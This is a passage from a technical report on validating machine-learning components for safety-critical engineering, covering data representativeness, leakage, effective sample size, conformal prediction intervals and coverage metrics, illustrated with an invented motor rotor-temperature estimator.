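The worn channel illustrates the main weakness of all these checks. Grids, pairs, distances and classifiers use only recorded factors, so even a perfect score shows only that the data are representative in those factors. If nobody logged the motor's age or the coolant mix, all 96 cells of the grid can be full even though every run used a new motor and fresh coolant.

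It also helps to check whether the recorded data fit the defined categories. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on AI planners for vehicle routes, cites two coverage measures from De Gelder and colleagues. The first is how much of the operating domain the recorded drives cover, and the second is how much of the recorded driving fits into the catalogue of defined scenarios. Drives that fit nowhere in the catalogue point to a missing category. Service records, warranty claims and mechanics can also reveal factors that no sensor measures.

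EASA's MLEAP report reviewed more than 80 publications and tools and identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether data are complete and representative. Its consortium tested selected methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks that included collision avoidance and damage detection in images. None of the tested methods could isolate even some of the factors. Most tools measure data quality in general. The methods gave encouraging results for tables and images but no useful results for numerical representations of speech.

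The consortium's more fundamental objection is that measuring completeness objectively requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of what happens in use, and the engineers don't. It recommends combining several methods, some applied before training and some using the trained model, and having experts interpret the results. As a first step, it would require developers to document which factors they considered, which method they chose and why. This requirement is modest, but unlike a score alone, it would let an assessor challenge the developers' reasoning.

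### Deriving the operating domain from recordings

If experts can't list all the conditions, recordings might supply them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the operating domain out of recorded data points. They place a bell-shaped function around each point, with the value 1 at the point itself and lower values further away. A formula combines the functions into a single score between 0 and 1:

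a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

Here a₁(x) is the value at condition x of the function around the first of N points. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The threshold is set from held-out recordings so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of future valid conditions. If engineers know of conditions outside the domain, an algorithm narrows the nearby functions until the score there is low enough.

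The method follows curved and broken shapes better than a convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that encloses all the points. Overlap with the true region was measured as their shared area divided by their combined area. On a banana-shaped test domain, the method's overlap was 0.775, compared with 0.338 for the hull. With sparse data in five dimensions, the default settings and a fixed threshold gave an overlap of at most 0.029, while a different width setting reached 0.591.

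Christensen and colleagues also tested the method on aircraft collision avoidance, where they knew the intended domain. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. When the method placed a test point inside the domain, it was right more than 99% of the time. But it recognised only 59% of the points that belonged to the vertical system's domain and 46% for the horizontal system, although the threshold was supposed to exclude no more than 10%. This happened because the 10% limit applies to new points that resemble the recordings, and the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain.

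They acknowledge that the domain therefore includes unsafe conditions that occur in the recordings and omits valid conditions that don't. Validation can also become circular, because a data set will always look complete when engineers compare it with a domain derived from it. The method merges repeated observations before it builds the domain, so the result shows which conditions occur but not how often, and it can't supply the weights. The method seems most useful for finding conditions that the experts forgot.

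### Random samples from a defined domain

The testing company TÜV AUSTRIA and Johannes Kepler University Linz take a stricter view. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) explains that machine-learning theory usually assumes that one unchanging real-world process produces all the data, one sample at a time, with each sample statistically independent of the others. Performance on a test is evidence of later performance only to the extent that this assumption holds.

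While the AI Act was still a draft, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) called on European regulators to require independent random test data, in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. They say that "sufficiently representative", a phrase now in Article 10 of the Act, is meaningless for test data unless the data are drawn at random from a well-defined distribution after the model is trained. They argue that small changes in the training set-up can produce very different models, and that a model can fail on an input that lies between several on which it works. The failure rate cannot be worked out from the design, so testers have to measure it. Under their proposal, developers must define the domain, derive minimum performance from a risk analysis, and test on independent random samples.

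No formula can describe all possible drives, so a procedure for drawing one sample defines the domain. The procedure has to be clear enough that independent experts would understand it the same way. For the motor, it might be to pick a car at random from all those sold, pick a random day, and record the first drive.

But sold cars have no temperature sensors in their rotors, and before the launch there are no sold cars. A practical compromise is to draw drives at random from the logs of an earlier model and replay their speeds, torques and coolant temperatures on a test bench with instrumented motors. The drives are then a random sample, at least of the owners who agreed to logging. The ten motors on the bench are not a random sample of anything, and the earlier model's owners may drive differently. (Changes after deployment are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

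Nessler and colleagues concede that the number of samples can become very large and that the effort is often inevitable. They allow testers to sample critical regions more often if the testers adapt the measures to match and justify this mathematically, as the weighted estimate does. Their case is strong when someone claims a rate, because a miss rate of 2.5% must refer to a defined population, and a hand-picked collection of drives does not represent one. It is weaker as a complete test method, because random drives are a poor way to find a fault that needs a one-in-10,000 condition. Nessler and colleagues also recognise that some applications need further tests outside the defined domain.

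### Near-copies on both sides of the split

The validation data must be independent of the data used to develop the component, and the validation samples should be independent of each other. If information about the validation data gets into development, which is called leakage, the results look better than they should. Nessler and colleagues count as leakage both correlations with the training data and anything the engineers already know about the test samples when they design the model.

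Leakage happens easily when data are recorded over time. Suppose a program assigns each reading from the motor at random, 80% to training and 20% to validation. There is then a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of a validation reading's two neighbours is in the training data. At two readings a second, and with the rotor heating at 0.2 °C per second, each neighbour differs from the validation reading by only 0.1 °C. A model that has memorised the training readings will therefore do well on this test, but it may do badly on the next real drive.

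The remedy is to keep related readings together and split by group. Which group depends on the claim:

- A split by drive tests new drives with motors that the model already knows.
- A split by motor or vehicle tests motors that it has never met, which is what a manufacturer needs for a car that it will sell in thousands.
- A split by period, with the latest months held back, also includes some effects of ageing and of changes in production.

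The rotor specification requires validation data from motors that supplied no training, tuning or calibration data. Data can still leak during processing. For example, a developer may scale the inputs using the average and spread of all recordings, including the validation drives. Another may duplicate rare hot drives to balance the data before splitting them, which can put exact copies in both the training and validation sets. Developers have to split the data before they calculate anything from them or duplicate recordings.

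### How many independent samples?

A clean split still leaves the readings within each validation drive closely related. For n samples in groups of m, where any two samples from the same group have correlation ρ and different groups are independent, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for n independent samples. The data are therefore worth

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

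independent samples. For a miss rate, ρ is the correlation between misses (1 for a miss, 0 otherwise), not between temperatures.

If 100 drives contain 1,000 samples each and the within-drive correlation is ρ = 0.5, the 100,000 samples carry as much information as 100,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.5), or about 200, independent samples. For a miss rate of 2.5%, treating all the samples as independent gives a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. The correct standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, 22 times as large.

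Recording each drive for longer or at a higher sampling rate hardly increases the effective sample size. With 10,000 samples per drive it is still 200, because it can't exceed the number of drives divided by ρ. Doubling the number of drives would double the effective size. The number of motors limits it in the same way. If those 100 drives came from only five motors, and two readings from the same motor had a correlation of just 0.2, the effective size would be about 5 / 0.2 = 25.

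The formula treats every pair of samples in a group as equally correlated. In a real drive, samples further apart in time are less correlated, so ρ has to be an average over all pairs. It also has to be estimated from data, and the estimate will be poor if misses are rare. The safest choice is to count each drive, or each motor, as one sample.

*Single-Valued Risk Estimation for Segmentation and Regression Software with Dependent Data* (Günther, Vollmer and Liggesmeyer, 2025) addresses the same problem for safety analysis. Its method gives a high-confidence upper bound on the probability that a regression component fails when the system uses it. Engineers can put this single number into a fault tree, a diagram that shows how individual failures combine into an accident.

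Proper covers handle dependent data by sorting it into sets whose members are independent of each other. In the example above, one set could contain the first sample from each of the 100 drives, the next set the second sample from each, and so on. Bounds based on proper covers are typically about as tight as those for 100 independent samples, not 200, because they must hold for any strength of correlation within a drive.

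Günther and colleagues can also select the confidence level automatically, by balancing it against the bound. For example, if 119 independent runs contain no miss, the miss rate is below 2.5% with 95% confidence. Pessimistically assuming that the component always fails in the remaining 5% of cases gives a total failure probability of about 7.4%. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to 3.8%, but the total falls to 4.8%.

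### How repeated use wears out a validation set

Even a perfect sample loses its value if the developers use it repeatedly, as they did with the test set in the 2021 motor study.

The same thing can happen with a pass mark. A component with a true miss rate of 2.5% has a 5% chance of completing 119 runs without a miss. If a team tries ten such versions with unrelated results, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. If the team tests them all on the same 119 runs, the chance would be lower, because similar versions tend to fail on the same runs, but still well above the 5% that the team would state in its final report.

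If the team plans for ten attempts, it can correct for them in advance by dividing the 5% by ten. This leaves 0.5% for each attempt, so the test needs 210 runs without a miss instead of 119. The correction is valid only if the developers learn just "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass. If they see which drives went wrong, they can repair exactly those, and no simple correction accounts for that.

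Nessler and colleagues therefore reject fixed test sets for certification, because nobody can rule out that information from them has reached the training process. They accept public benchmarks for comparing research methods, but not for approving a product. Drawing new data for every release is expensive when each run needs an instrumented motor. It is cheaper for the separate test team to hold several sealed sets, log every use, and switch to a new one after a failure that the developers need to study. The set that exposed the failure can then join the tuning data.

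## How prediction intervals are produced

The rotor network outputs only a single temperature. Engineers can add an interval afterwards, using the network's errors on data outside its training set, or train a model that outputs a range directly. The methods differ mainly in the assumptions they require for the 97.5% figure to be correct.

### Percentiles of held-out errors

The simplest method uses a finished network and a set of calibration cases with known temperatures. The engineers subtract each estimate from the true value, sort the errors, and find the 1.25th and 98.75th percentiles. If these are −8.5 and +9.5 °C, the interval for an estimate of 142 °C is 133.5 to 151.5 °C. The method assumes that future errors will resemble the calibration errors, but it does not assume that the errors follow a normal distribution.

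A random forest does not need separate calibration cases. Each tree is trained on a random part of the training data, so the error for each training case can be calculated using only the trees that were not trained on it. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021), a review of interval methods, describes this "out-of-bag" variant.

With few cases, plain percentiles give intervals that are slightly too narrow. Suppose 39 of 40 calibration cases (97.5%) have an absolute error of at most 9 °C, and the engineers use ±9 °C. The chance that a new error is no larger than the 39th smallest of the 40 errors is only 39 in 41, or 95.1%, as the rank argument below shows. The intervals also have the same width for every input, whether the motor has run steadily for an hour or has just restarted hot.

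### Networks that predict a mean and a variance

A network can have two outputs, the expected temperature μ and a variance σ², which describes how far the true value y is likely to lie from μ. Training minimises the average of

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The first term of the loss is large when the error is large and the predicted variance is small, and the second term keeps the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. For cases with identical inputs, the loss is lowest when μ is the mean of their target values and σ² is the average squared distance of those values from μ. The 97.5% interval is μ ± 2.24σ. If the network predicts σ = 2 °C in steady running and 5 °C after a hot restart, the intervals are μ ± 4.5 °C and μ ± 11.2 °C.

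The factor 2.24 comes from the normal distribution, and the motor studies showed errors far larger than that distribution allows. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the predicted σ might be unreliable even with unlimited data, because real data are rarely normal. The predicted variances also tend to be too small, because the network learns them from its training errors.

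A Gaussian process also produces a mean and a variance. It treats the temperatures at any set of inputs as jointly normal, and the engineers choose a function that sets how closely temperatures at similar inputs resemble each other. The intervals are right if both assumptions are right, but otherwise a 95% interval may contain far fewer than 95% of the true values, as Papadopoulos and Haralambous (2023) warn in *Reliable Prediction Intervals with Regression Neural Networks*. The standard calculation takes about 1,000 times as long with ten times as much training data.

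### Quantile regression

Quantile regression needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. The network learns a percentile of the temperature for each input, such as the level q that the rotor exceeds in only 2.5% of cases with that input. Training uses the pinball loss, which for the 97.5th percentile is

0.975 × (y − q) if y is above q, and 0.025 × (q − y) otherwise

The loss is 39 times as large when the prediction q is 1 °C too low as when it is 1 °C too high. Raising q slightly reduces the loss by 0.975 per degree for each case above q and increases it by 0.025 per degree for each case below. These effects balance when 2.5% of cases lie above q, which makes q the 97.5th percentile. A two-sided 97.5% interval needs two outputs, for the 1.25th and 98.75th percentiles.

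The main weakness is a lack of data in the tails. With 1,000 training cases, only about 12 lie above the 98.75th percentile, and the model has to learn from these how the percentile changes with speed, torque and coolant temperature. The method also doesn't guarantee coverage on new data. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) cites an earlier study in which the coverage of such networks ranged from the nominal 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings. The predicted lower percentile can also exceed the upper one, although this is rare when the two are far apart.

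### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately from different random starting values. Where the training data leave the answer open, the networks tend to disagree, and their disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty. If each network also predicts a variance, the total is

total variance = variance of the estimates + average of the predicted variances

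Suppose five rotor networks estimate 140, 141, 142, 143 and 144 °C, and each predicts a standard deviation of 4 °C. The variance between the estimates is 2 and the predicted noise variance is 16, so the total variance is 18. This gives a standard deviation of 4.2 °C and a 97.5% interval of 142 ± 9.5 °C. An interval based only on the disagreement between the networks would be ±3.2 °C, because it leaves out the noise.

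Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network. During operation, a program calculates many estimates, each with a different random part of the network switched off. In *Neural Networks based Conformal Prediction for Pipeline Structural Response*, El Mekkaoui, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) used this method to predict the strain in a subsea pipeline caught by a ship's anchor. They advise caution because the spread of the estimates may be a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty and depends on how much of the network is switched off.

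Both methods assume that disagreement increases wherever errors do, but five networks all trained on data without hot restarts may agree closely on the same wrong temperature. The usual formula for turning the total variance into an interval also assumes a normal distribution.

### Interval models and scenario optimisation

Engineers can also search directly for the narrowest band that contains enough of the data. Lam and Zhang (2022), in *Prediction Intervals for Simulation Metamodeling*, train a network to output a lower and an upper limit. The network's loss is the average interval width plus a penalty if too few training cases lie inside. They then use held-out data to set the penalty's weight so that coverage reaches its target with a chosen confidence.

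An interval predictor model is stricter because its band has to contain every training case. For example, the upper and lower limits might be polynomials in speed and torque, with an optimiser choosing the coefficients that make the band as narrow as possible on average. Scenario optimisation theory gives an upper bound on how often new cases will fall outside the band. This bound is possible because only the few training cases that the band touches determine where it lies, so removing any other case would leave it unchanged.

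*Learning bounds on a model*, an online tutorial for engineers, gives the bound for convex problems, in which any local optimum is also the best solution overall. For n independent training cases and d adjustable parameters, the miss rate exceeds ε with a probability of at most

β = Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. With one parameter, such as a constant width around an existing estimate, the sum is just (1 − ε)ⁿ. A miss rate of at most 2.5% with 95% confidence then takes 119 cases, the same number as a test with no misses. With ten parameters it takes about 625.

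The tutorial fits a quadratic band with six parameters to 100 points. All 100 lie inside the band, but the software guarantees a coverage of only 77%. This corresponds to a β of one in a million by the formula. At the more usual 95% confidence, the same band would have a guaranteed coverage of about 90%.

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the bound on the network's miss rate is looser. The bound depends on the number of training cases that determine the solution, which usually takes a lot of computation to find. If 10 out of 1,000 cases determine it, the miss rate is guaranteed with 95% confidence to be at most 6.2%, compared with 1.6% for a convex model with ten parameters. When data are plentiful, the tutorial recommends measuring the miss rate on separate data instead, because the result is valid even if something went wrong in training.

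### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction also uses separate data, but to set the width of the interval. It works with any network and guarantees a minimum average coverage for any number of calibration cases. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2002 under the name "inductive" conformal prediction. For a 97.5% interval, the steps are:

1. Finish training and tuning the network, and make no further changes to it.
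2. Run it on n calibration cases and compute each absolute error, |true value − estimate|.
3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1) × 0.975⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error Q.
4. For every new input, output the range from estimate − Q to estimate + Q.

For the invented motor, suppose the engineers record 199 independent drives and pick one reading at random from the hot part of each. Then k = 200 × 0.975 = 195, so Q is the fifth largest of the 199 errors. If the five largest are 14.8, 11.5, 10.2, 9.6 and 9.1 °C, then Q is 9.1 °C, and an estimate of 142 °C gets an interval from 132.9 to 151.1 °C. The interval would be just as wide if the largest error had been 50 °C instead of 14.8 °C.

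The guarantee is that if the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable,

P(new true value lies in its interval) ≥ 0.975

The proof, which Angelopoulos and Bates give in full, uses only the ranks of the errors. Exchangeability means that the order of the cases carries no information. If no two errors are equal, the new case's error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to n + 1 (largest) among itself and the n calibration errors. It is no larger than Q exactly when its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). This probability is at least 0.975 because k was rounded up, and the rounding adds no more than 1/(n + 1). In the example, the probability is 195/200, or exactly 97.5%.

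By the same argument, a finite interval with 97.5% coverage requires at least 39 calibration cases. With n = 39, k = 40 × 0.975 = 39, so Q is the largest error. With n = 38, k is 38.025 rounded up to 39, but there are only 38 errors, so the method has to output an infinitely wide interval. A program that uses the largest error instead, without warning, gives less coverage than stated. With 20 cases, for example, the coverage is 20/21, or 95.2%.

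Papadopoulos and Haralambous choose calibration sets of 99, 199, 299 cases and so on, so that no rounding is needed at 95% or 99%. For 97.5%, sizes one less than a multiple of 40, such as 39, 119, 199 or 999, avoid rounding. Sorting the errors and counting to the k-th is also safer than calling a percentile function, because many of these functions interpolate between two errors by default.

The proof requires no assumptions about the network or the distribution of its errors, so even a network that always outputs 80 °C would reach 97.5% coverage, though its interval would be too wide to be useful. The proof holds only if the calibration errors and the new error are exchangeable. If the calibration drives all took place in winter and the next one is in August, the new error is no longer equally likely to have any rank. The same is true if the developers adjust the network after looking at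 the calibration errors.

### The coverage from one calibration set

The 97.5% coverage is an average over both new cases and calibration sets. Lam and Zhang distinguish this from the coverage of one fixed interval model, which is the coverage that matters for a motor sold with a single value of Q. That value may be too small if the calibration set happened to contain few large errors.

The size of this effect follows from a result in Vovk (2012), *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. Replace each calibration error by the share of all possible future errors that are smaller. If the cases are independent and the errors continuous, these shares are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors. The coverage obtained with Q is the k-th smallest of the n numbers, and it follows a

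Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

distribution. Its mean is p = k/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/(n + 2)). With n = 1,000, k is 976 and the distribution is Beta(976, 25), with a mean of 0.975 and a standard deviation of about 0.005. The last column of the table gives a stricter choice of k:

| Calibration cases n | k | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage reached by 95% of calibration sets | k for at least 97.5% coverage with 95% confidence |
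|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 39 | 2.4 points | 92.6% | not possible |
| 119 | 117 | 1.4 points | 94.8% | 119 |
| 199 | 195 | 1.1 points | 95.5% | 198 |
| 1,000 | 976 | 0.5 points | 96.6% | 984 |

Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration cases sufficient for most purposes, and illustrate this with 90% intervals. Their advice is less reassuring for 97.5% intervals, where the coverage will usually be between 96.6% and 98.3%, so the miss rate can vary by a factor of two, from 1.7% to 3.4%. In about 47% of calibration sets, the coverage is below 97.5%.

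*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) demonstrates the same effect by repeating the calibration many times on synthetic data. With small calibration sets, the coverage varies so much that the average guarantee is a poor guide to the coverage of any one interval model. The paper therefore changes the percentile used for Q to obtain a guarantee that is still informative with few cases.

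Vovk's result leads to a correction of this kind. The engineers choose the smallest k for which the chance of n − k or fewer misses in n cases would be at most 5% if the true miss rate were 2.5%. With 1,000 cases, they would use the 984th smallest error instead of the 976th. This turns the prediction interval into a tolerance interval without assuming a normal distribution. It again requires at least 119 cases. It seems the better choice for a safety claim about one released component.

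Vovk also gives a simpler but cruder formula. With 1,000 cases and k = 976, it guarantees coverage of only about 93.6% at 95% confidence, compared with 96.6% from the exact calculation.

### One-sided bounds

Absolute errors don't distinguish underestimates from overestimates. The guarantee limits total misses to 2.5% but not how they are split between the two, so all of them could be underestimates. The 1.25% listed for the dangerous side in the earlier table of three readings depended on a symmetric distribution.

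For the rotor, the remedy is to sort the signed errors (true value minus estimate) and use the k-th smallest as Q. By the same rank argument, the true temperature is at most estimate + Q with a probability of at least 97.5%. If two of the five largest absolute errors, 11.5 and 9.1 °C, were overestimates, the five largest underestimates might be 14.8, 10.2, 9.6, 8.4 and 7.9 °C. Q would then be 7.9 °C, and the upper bound for an estimate of 142 °C would be 149.9 °C.

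If both directions matter, the engineers can calculate a separate bound for each, with an allowed miss rate of 1.25% per side. Each bound then needs at least 79 calibration cases instead of 39.

### Intervals whose width varies

An interval of ±9.1 °C may be too wide for steady running and too narrow after a hot restart. Conformal prediction can use scores other than the plain error, as long as the engineers fix the formula before calibration. One option is to divide each absolute error by the uncertainty u that a model predicts for that input, such as the σ of a mean-variance network or the spread of an ensemble. If the k-th smallest ratio is 2.5, the interval is the estimate ± 2.5u, which gives ±5 °C where u is 2 °C and ±12.5 °C where u is 5 °C. El Mekkaoui and colleagues did this for the pipeline, with both Monte Carlo dropout and a mean-variance network.

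Romano and colleagues object that u usually comes from training errors, which may not show where the network will do badly on new data. Calibration can correct the average width but not a wrong pattern of widths. Their alternative, conformalized quantile regression, starts from a quantile network with a lower output L and an upper output U. For each calibration case with true value y, the score is

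E = max(L − y, y − U)

The score E is the distance from the true value to the nearer limit of the range, and it is negative if the value lies inside the range. The engineers take the k-th smallest score, Q, and output the range from L − Q to U + Q, which is narrower than the original if Q is negative. Suppose the network gives 136 to 147 °C for one input and 131 to 153 °C for another, and Q is 0.8 °C. The intervals become 135.2 to 147.8 °C and 130.2 to 153.8 °C.

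The coverage guarantee and its proof are the same as before, with E in place of the absolute error. In a simulated example with strongly varying noise, the average width of a 90% interval was 1.99, compared with 2.91 for the constant-width method. The guarantee still holds only on average over all inputs, so misses could concentrate in hot restarts.

For a one-sided bound, the network needs only the 97.5th percentile U, and the score is y − U. Romano and colleagues prove that engineers can also calibrate the upper and lower limits separately, at the price of somewhat wider intervals. (Their theorem as printed leaves out the n + 1 correction that its proof relies on. With 40 cases, a 97.5% bound without the correction would reach only the 95.1% of the first example.)

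### Calibration cases that depend on each other

Related readings reduce the effective size of a calibration set, just as they do for validation data, and they also invalidate the rank argument. If 1,000 calibration readings come from 20 drives and the errors within each drive are almost identical, the engineers effectively have only 20 cases, which is too few for a finite 97.5% interval. The formula would still return the 976th smallest error, and the engineers could not detect the problem from the output.

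Keeping related readings in the same data set prevents leakage but doesn't solve this problem. El Mekkaoui and colleagues had about 500 simulation runs of ten data points each and kept each run in one set, so their calibration sets contained roughly 500 points from only 50 runs. A point from a new run is not exchangeable with these, because each calibration point shares its run with nine others in the set, and none of them come from the new point's run. If the ten errors in each run were nearly the same, the standard deviation of the coverage would be about 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.7.

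The simplest solution is to calculate one score per drive. Scoring one random reading from each drive, as in the 199-drive example, gives a guarantee for a random reading from a new drive. The engineers can instead use the largest underestimate in the hot part of each drive. If Q is the k-th smallest of these, the rotor has at least a 97.5% probability of never getting hotter than estimate + Q during the hot part of a new drive. This matches the rotor specification, which limits the share of runs that contain a large underestimate. The bound will be wider than one for single readings.

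The drives also have to be exchangeable. If the 199 drives come from ten motors, the guarantee covers further drives with those ten motors, but not a drive with an eleventh motor whose magnets run hotter. For a claim about new motors, each motor counts as only one independent case, so a finite 97.5% interval would need at least 39 instrumented motors.

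## Measuring the coverage and width of the intervals

Prediction intervals with a nominal level of 97.5% may contain far fewer than 97.5% of the true values if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Engineers therefore run the finished component on validation data and count how many true values fall outside their intervals.

### Coverage and width

Measured coverage is the share of the N validation cases whose true value lies inside its interval:

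PICP = (true values inside their intervals) / N

PICP stands for "prediction interval coverage probability", although it is a count from one sample, not a probability. The mean width is the average distance between the upper and lower limits.

Coverage and width have to be judged together. If the rotor network output "−50 to 250 °C" every time, its coverage would be 100%, but the interval would be too wide to use. The review by Dewolf and colleagues found a similar problem when it tested interval methods on ten public data sets with a nominal level of 90%. Two of the data sets concern comments on blogs and Facebook, where a few posts attract a huge number of comments. On these two, deep ensembles and mean-variance networks covered 96% to 97% of cases, but their intervals were about a hundred times as wide as those of other methods.

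A mean width in degrees is hard to compare with results for other quantities, so many papers divide it by the range of the true values (highest minus lowest) and call the result the normalised mean width. The normalised width therefore depends on the two most extreme true values in the test. In the turbine study by Barry-Straume and colleagues, one method had nearly the same mean width at take-off (37.4 °C) and in climb (37.9 °C), but the normalised widths were 10.6% and 15.9% because the gas temperature varied over about 350 °C at take-off and only 240 °C in climb.

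Dewolf and colleagues suggest a more informative divisor, the width of an interval that ignores the inputs and runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all true values. The calibrated intervals of a random forest were 19% as wide as this for the power output of a gas and steam plant, and 93% as wide for a data set on school pupils' achievement. Coverage was about 90% in both cases, but the model had learned almost nothing from its inputs in the pupil data.

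For the rotor, degrees are the better unit for width because the error margin is also in degrees. Width has no correct value of its own, so it may not help to validate a single model, as Pernot (2023) points out in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*. Here, however, it can be compared with the 10 °C error margin. Engineers also need more than the mean width, because an average of 18 °C could come from 14 °C in steady running and 34 °C in the one drive in five that begins with a restart. Coverage is also only an average over all conditions.

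### How precise is a measured coverage?

Suppose 1,000 independent validation cases contain 25 misses. The measured coverage is 97.5%, but another 1,000 cases would probably give a different count. If every case has the same probability p of a miss, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the exact 95% confidence interval for p runs from 1.6% to 3.7%. If p were 1.6%, the chance of 25 or more misses would be 2.5%, and if p were 3.7%, the chance of 25 or fewer would also be 2.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the true coverage is therefore 96.3% to 98.4%.

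This scatter appears in the results of Dewolf and colleagues, who repeated each experiment on 50 random splits of the data. Their smallest data set, on traffic in São Paulo, has 135 cases, which left 27 for testing and 54 for calibration. At a nominal level of 90%, the binomial formula and the formula for calibration luck from the previous section together predict a standard deviation in coverage of 7.0 percentage points. The observed values for the eight calibrated models ranged from 5.6 to 8.2. For the Facebook data, with about 8,200 test cases, the predicted and observed values are both 0.4.

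A safety claim requires more than a measured coverage of 97.5%, because the engineers have to rule out that the true coverage is lower. To do so with 95% confidence, they need so few misses that a component with a true miss rate of 2.5% would have at most a 5% chance of doing as well. For m misses in n cases, this means

Σ C(n, i) × 0.025ⁱ × 0.975ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to m

With 1,000 cases, the sum is 3.6% for 16 misses and 5.8% for 17, so at most 16 misses are allowed. This is a measured coverage of 98.4%. The 25 misses in the example would demonstrate a coverage of only 96.5%.

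With no misses, the sum has a single term, 0.975ⁿ, which gives the familiar minimum of 119 cases. Every miss makes the required sample larger:

| Misses | Smallest number of independent cases | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 100% |
| 1 | 188 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 250 | 99.2% |
| 3 | 308 | 99.0% |
| 9 | 625 | 98.6% |
| 16 | 968 | 98.3% |

A team has to choose its row before the test. Suppose it plans 119 runs, finds one miss, and then continues to 188, hoping to find no more. A component with a true miss rate of 2.5% would have a 4.9% chance of passing at 119 runs and a further 2.6% chance of passing at 188, so the team's confidence would be 92.5% instead of 95%.

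Engineers should also avoid the textbook approximation p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With no misses, it gives an interval from 0 to 0 even after only five runs, which wrongly implies that the component never fails. *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024) uses the Wilson interval with a continuity correction, an approximation that doesn't have this fault. For 25 misses in 1,000, it gives 1.7% to 3.7%, almost the same as the exact interval.

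All these figures are valid only if the cases are independent. If the 1,000 cases are readings from 20 drives, the effective sample size is much smaller and the exact interval is far too narrow.

### The interval score

Coverage treats a miss by 0.1 °C and a miss by 20 °C alike, although only the second is likely to damage a rotor. The interval score takes the distance into account. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* gives the formula for an interval from L to U, a true value y and an allowed miss rate α:

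score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer limit, if y lies outside)

The average over all cases is in the same unit as the estimate, and lower is better. For a 97.5% interval, α is 0.025, so every degree by which a true value misses its interval costs as much as 80 degrees of width. Two invented rotor models, each tested on 1,000 cases, show the effect:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
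| Mean width | 18 °C | 16 °C |
| Misses | 25 | 25 |
| Average distance of a miss | 1 °C | 4 °C |
| Penalty per case | 80 × 0.025 × 1 = 2 °C | 80 × 0.025 × 4 = 8 °C |
| Interval score | 20 °C | 24 °C |

Model B has the same coverage as model A and narrower intervals, so it is better on those two measures. But model A has the better interval score because its misses are much smaller. The score also penalises useless width, since an interval 60 °C wide that never misses would score 60 °C.

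The factor 2/α has the same role as the unequal weights in the pinball loss. It makes the score lowest on average when the limits are the true 1.25th and 98.75th percentiles. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) recommends proper scores particularly when the data are not exchangeable and the coverage guarantee therefore no longer holds.

The score penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, which is a drawback for the rotor. With a one-sided bound, engineers can instead use the average pinball loss, which is also a proper score and penalises values above the bound far more heavily than values below it.

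The score is also sensitive to rare large errors. A single miss of 30 °C in 1,000 cases adds 2.4 °C to the average, enough to reverse many comparisons. The score doesn't show whether the coverage is right either. A third model with a mean width of 12 °C and 50 misses in 1,000 cases, averaging 0.8 °C, would score 15.2 °C and beat both models in the table, although its coverage would be only 95%. The interval score is useful for choosing between models tested on the same data, but checking a claim of 97.5% coverage still requires counting the misses.

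Conformal prediction outputs an infinitely wide interval if it has too few calibration cases, and one such interval would make the average width infinite. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* leaves these intervals out of the average and reports their share separately.

### The coverage-width criterion

Engineering papers often use another combined figure, the coverage-width criterion (CWC), which Khosravi and colleagues introduced in 2011. With W for the mean width, normalised or in degrees, it is

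CWC = W if PICP reaches the target

CWC = W × (1 + e^(−η × (PICP − target))) if it does not

Lower values of the criterion are better. The constant η determines how steeply the penalty rises. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses the criterion as its main measure and sets η to 50.

*Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019), a paper on wind power, criticizes the original criterion for being much more sensitive to coverage than to width. It describes two sets of intervals with similar coverage, where the criterion gives the much wider set the better value. The same can happen with a 97.5% target. Suppose one rotor model has 25 misses in 1,000 cases and a mean width of 30 °C, and another has 26 misses and a mean width of 16 °C. The first meets the target and gets a value of 30. The second falls short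 by 0.1 percentage points, which multiplies its width by 1 + e^0.05, or 2.05, and gives it a worse value of 32.8.

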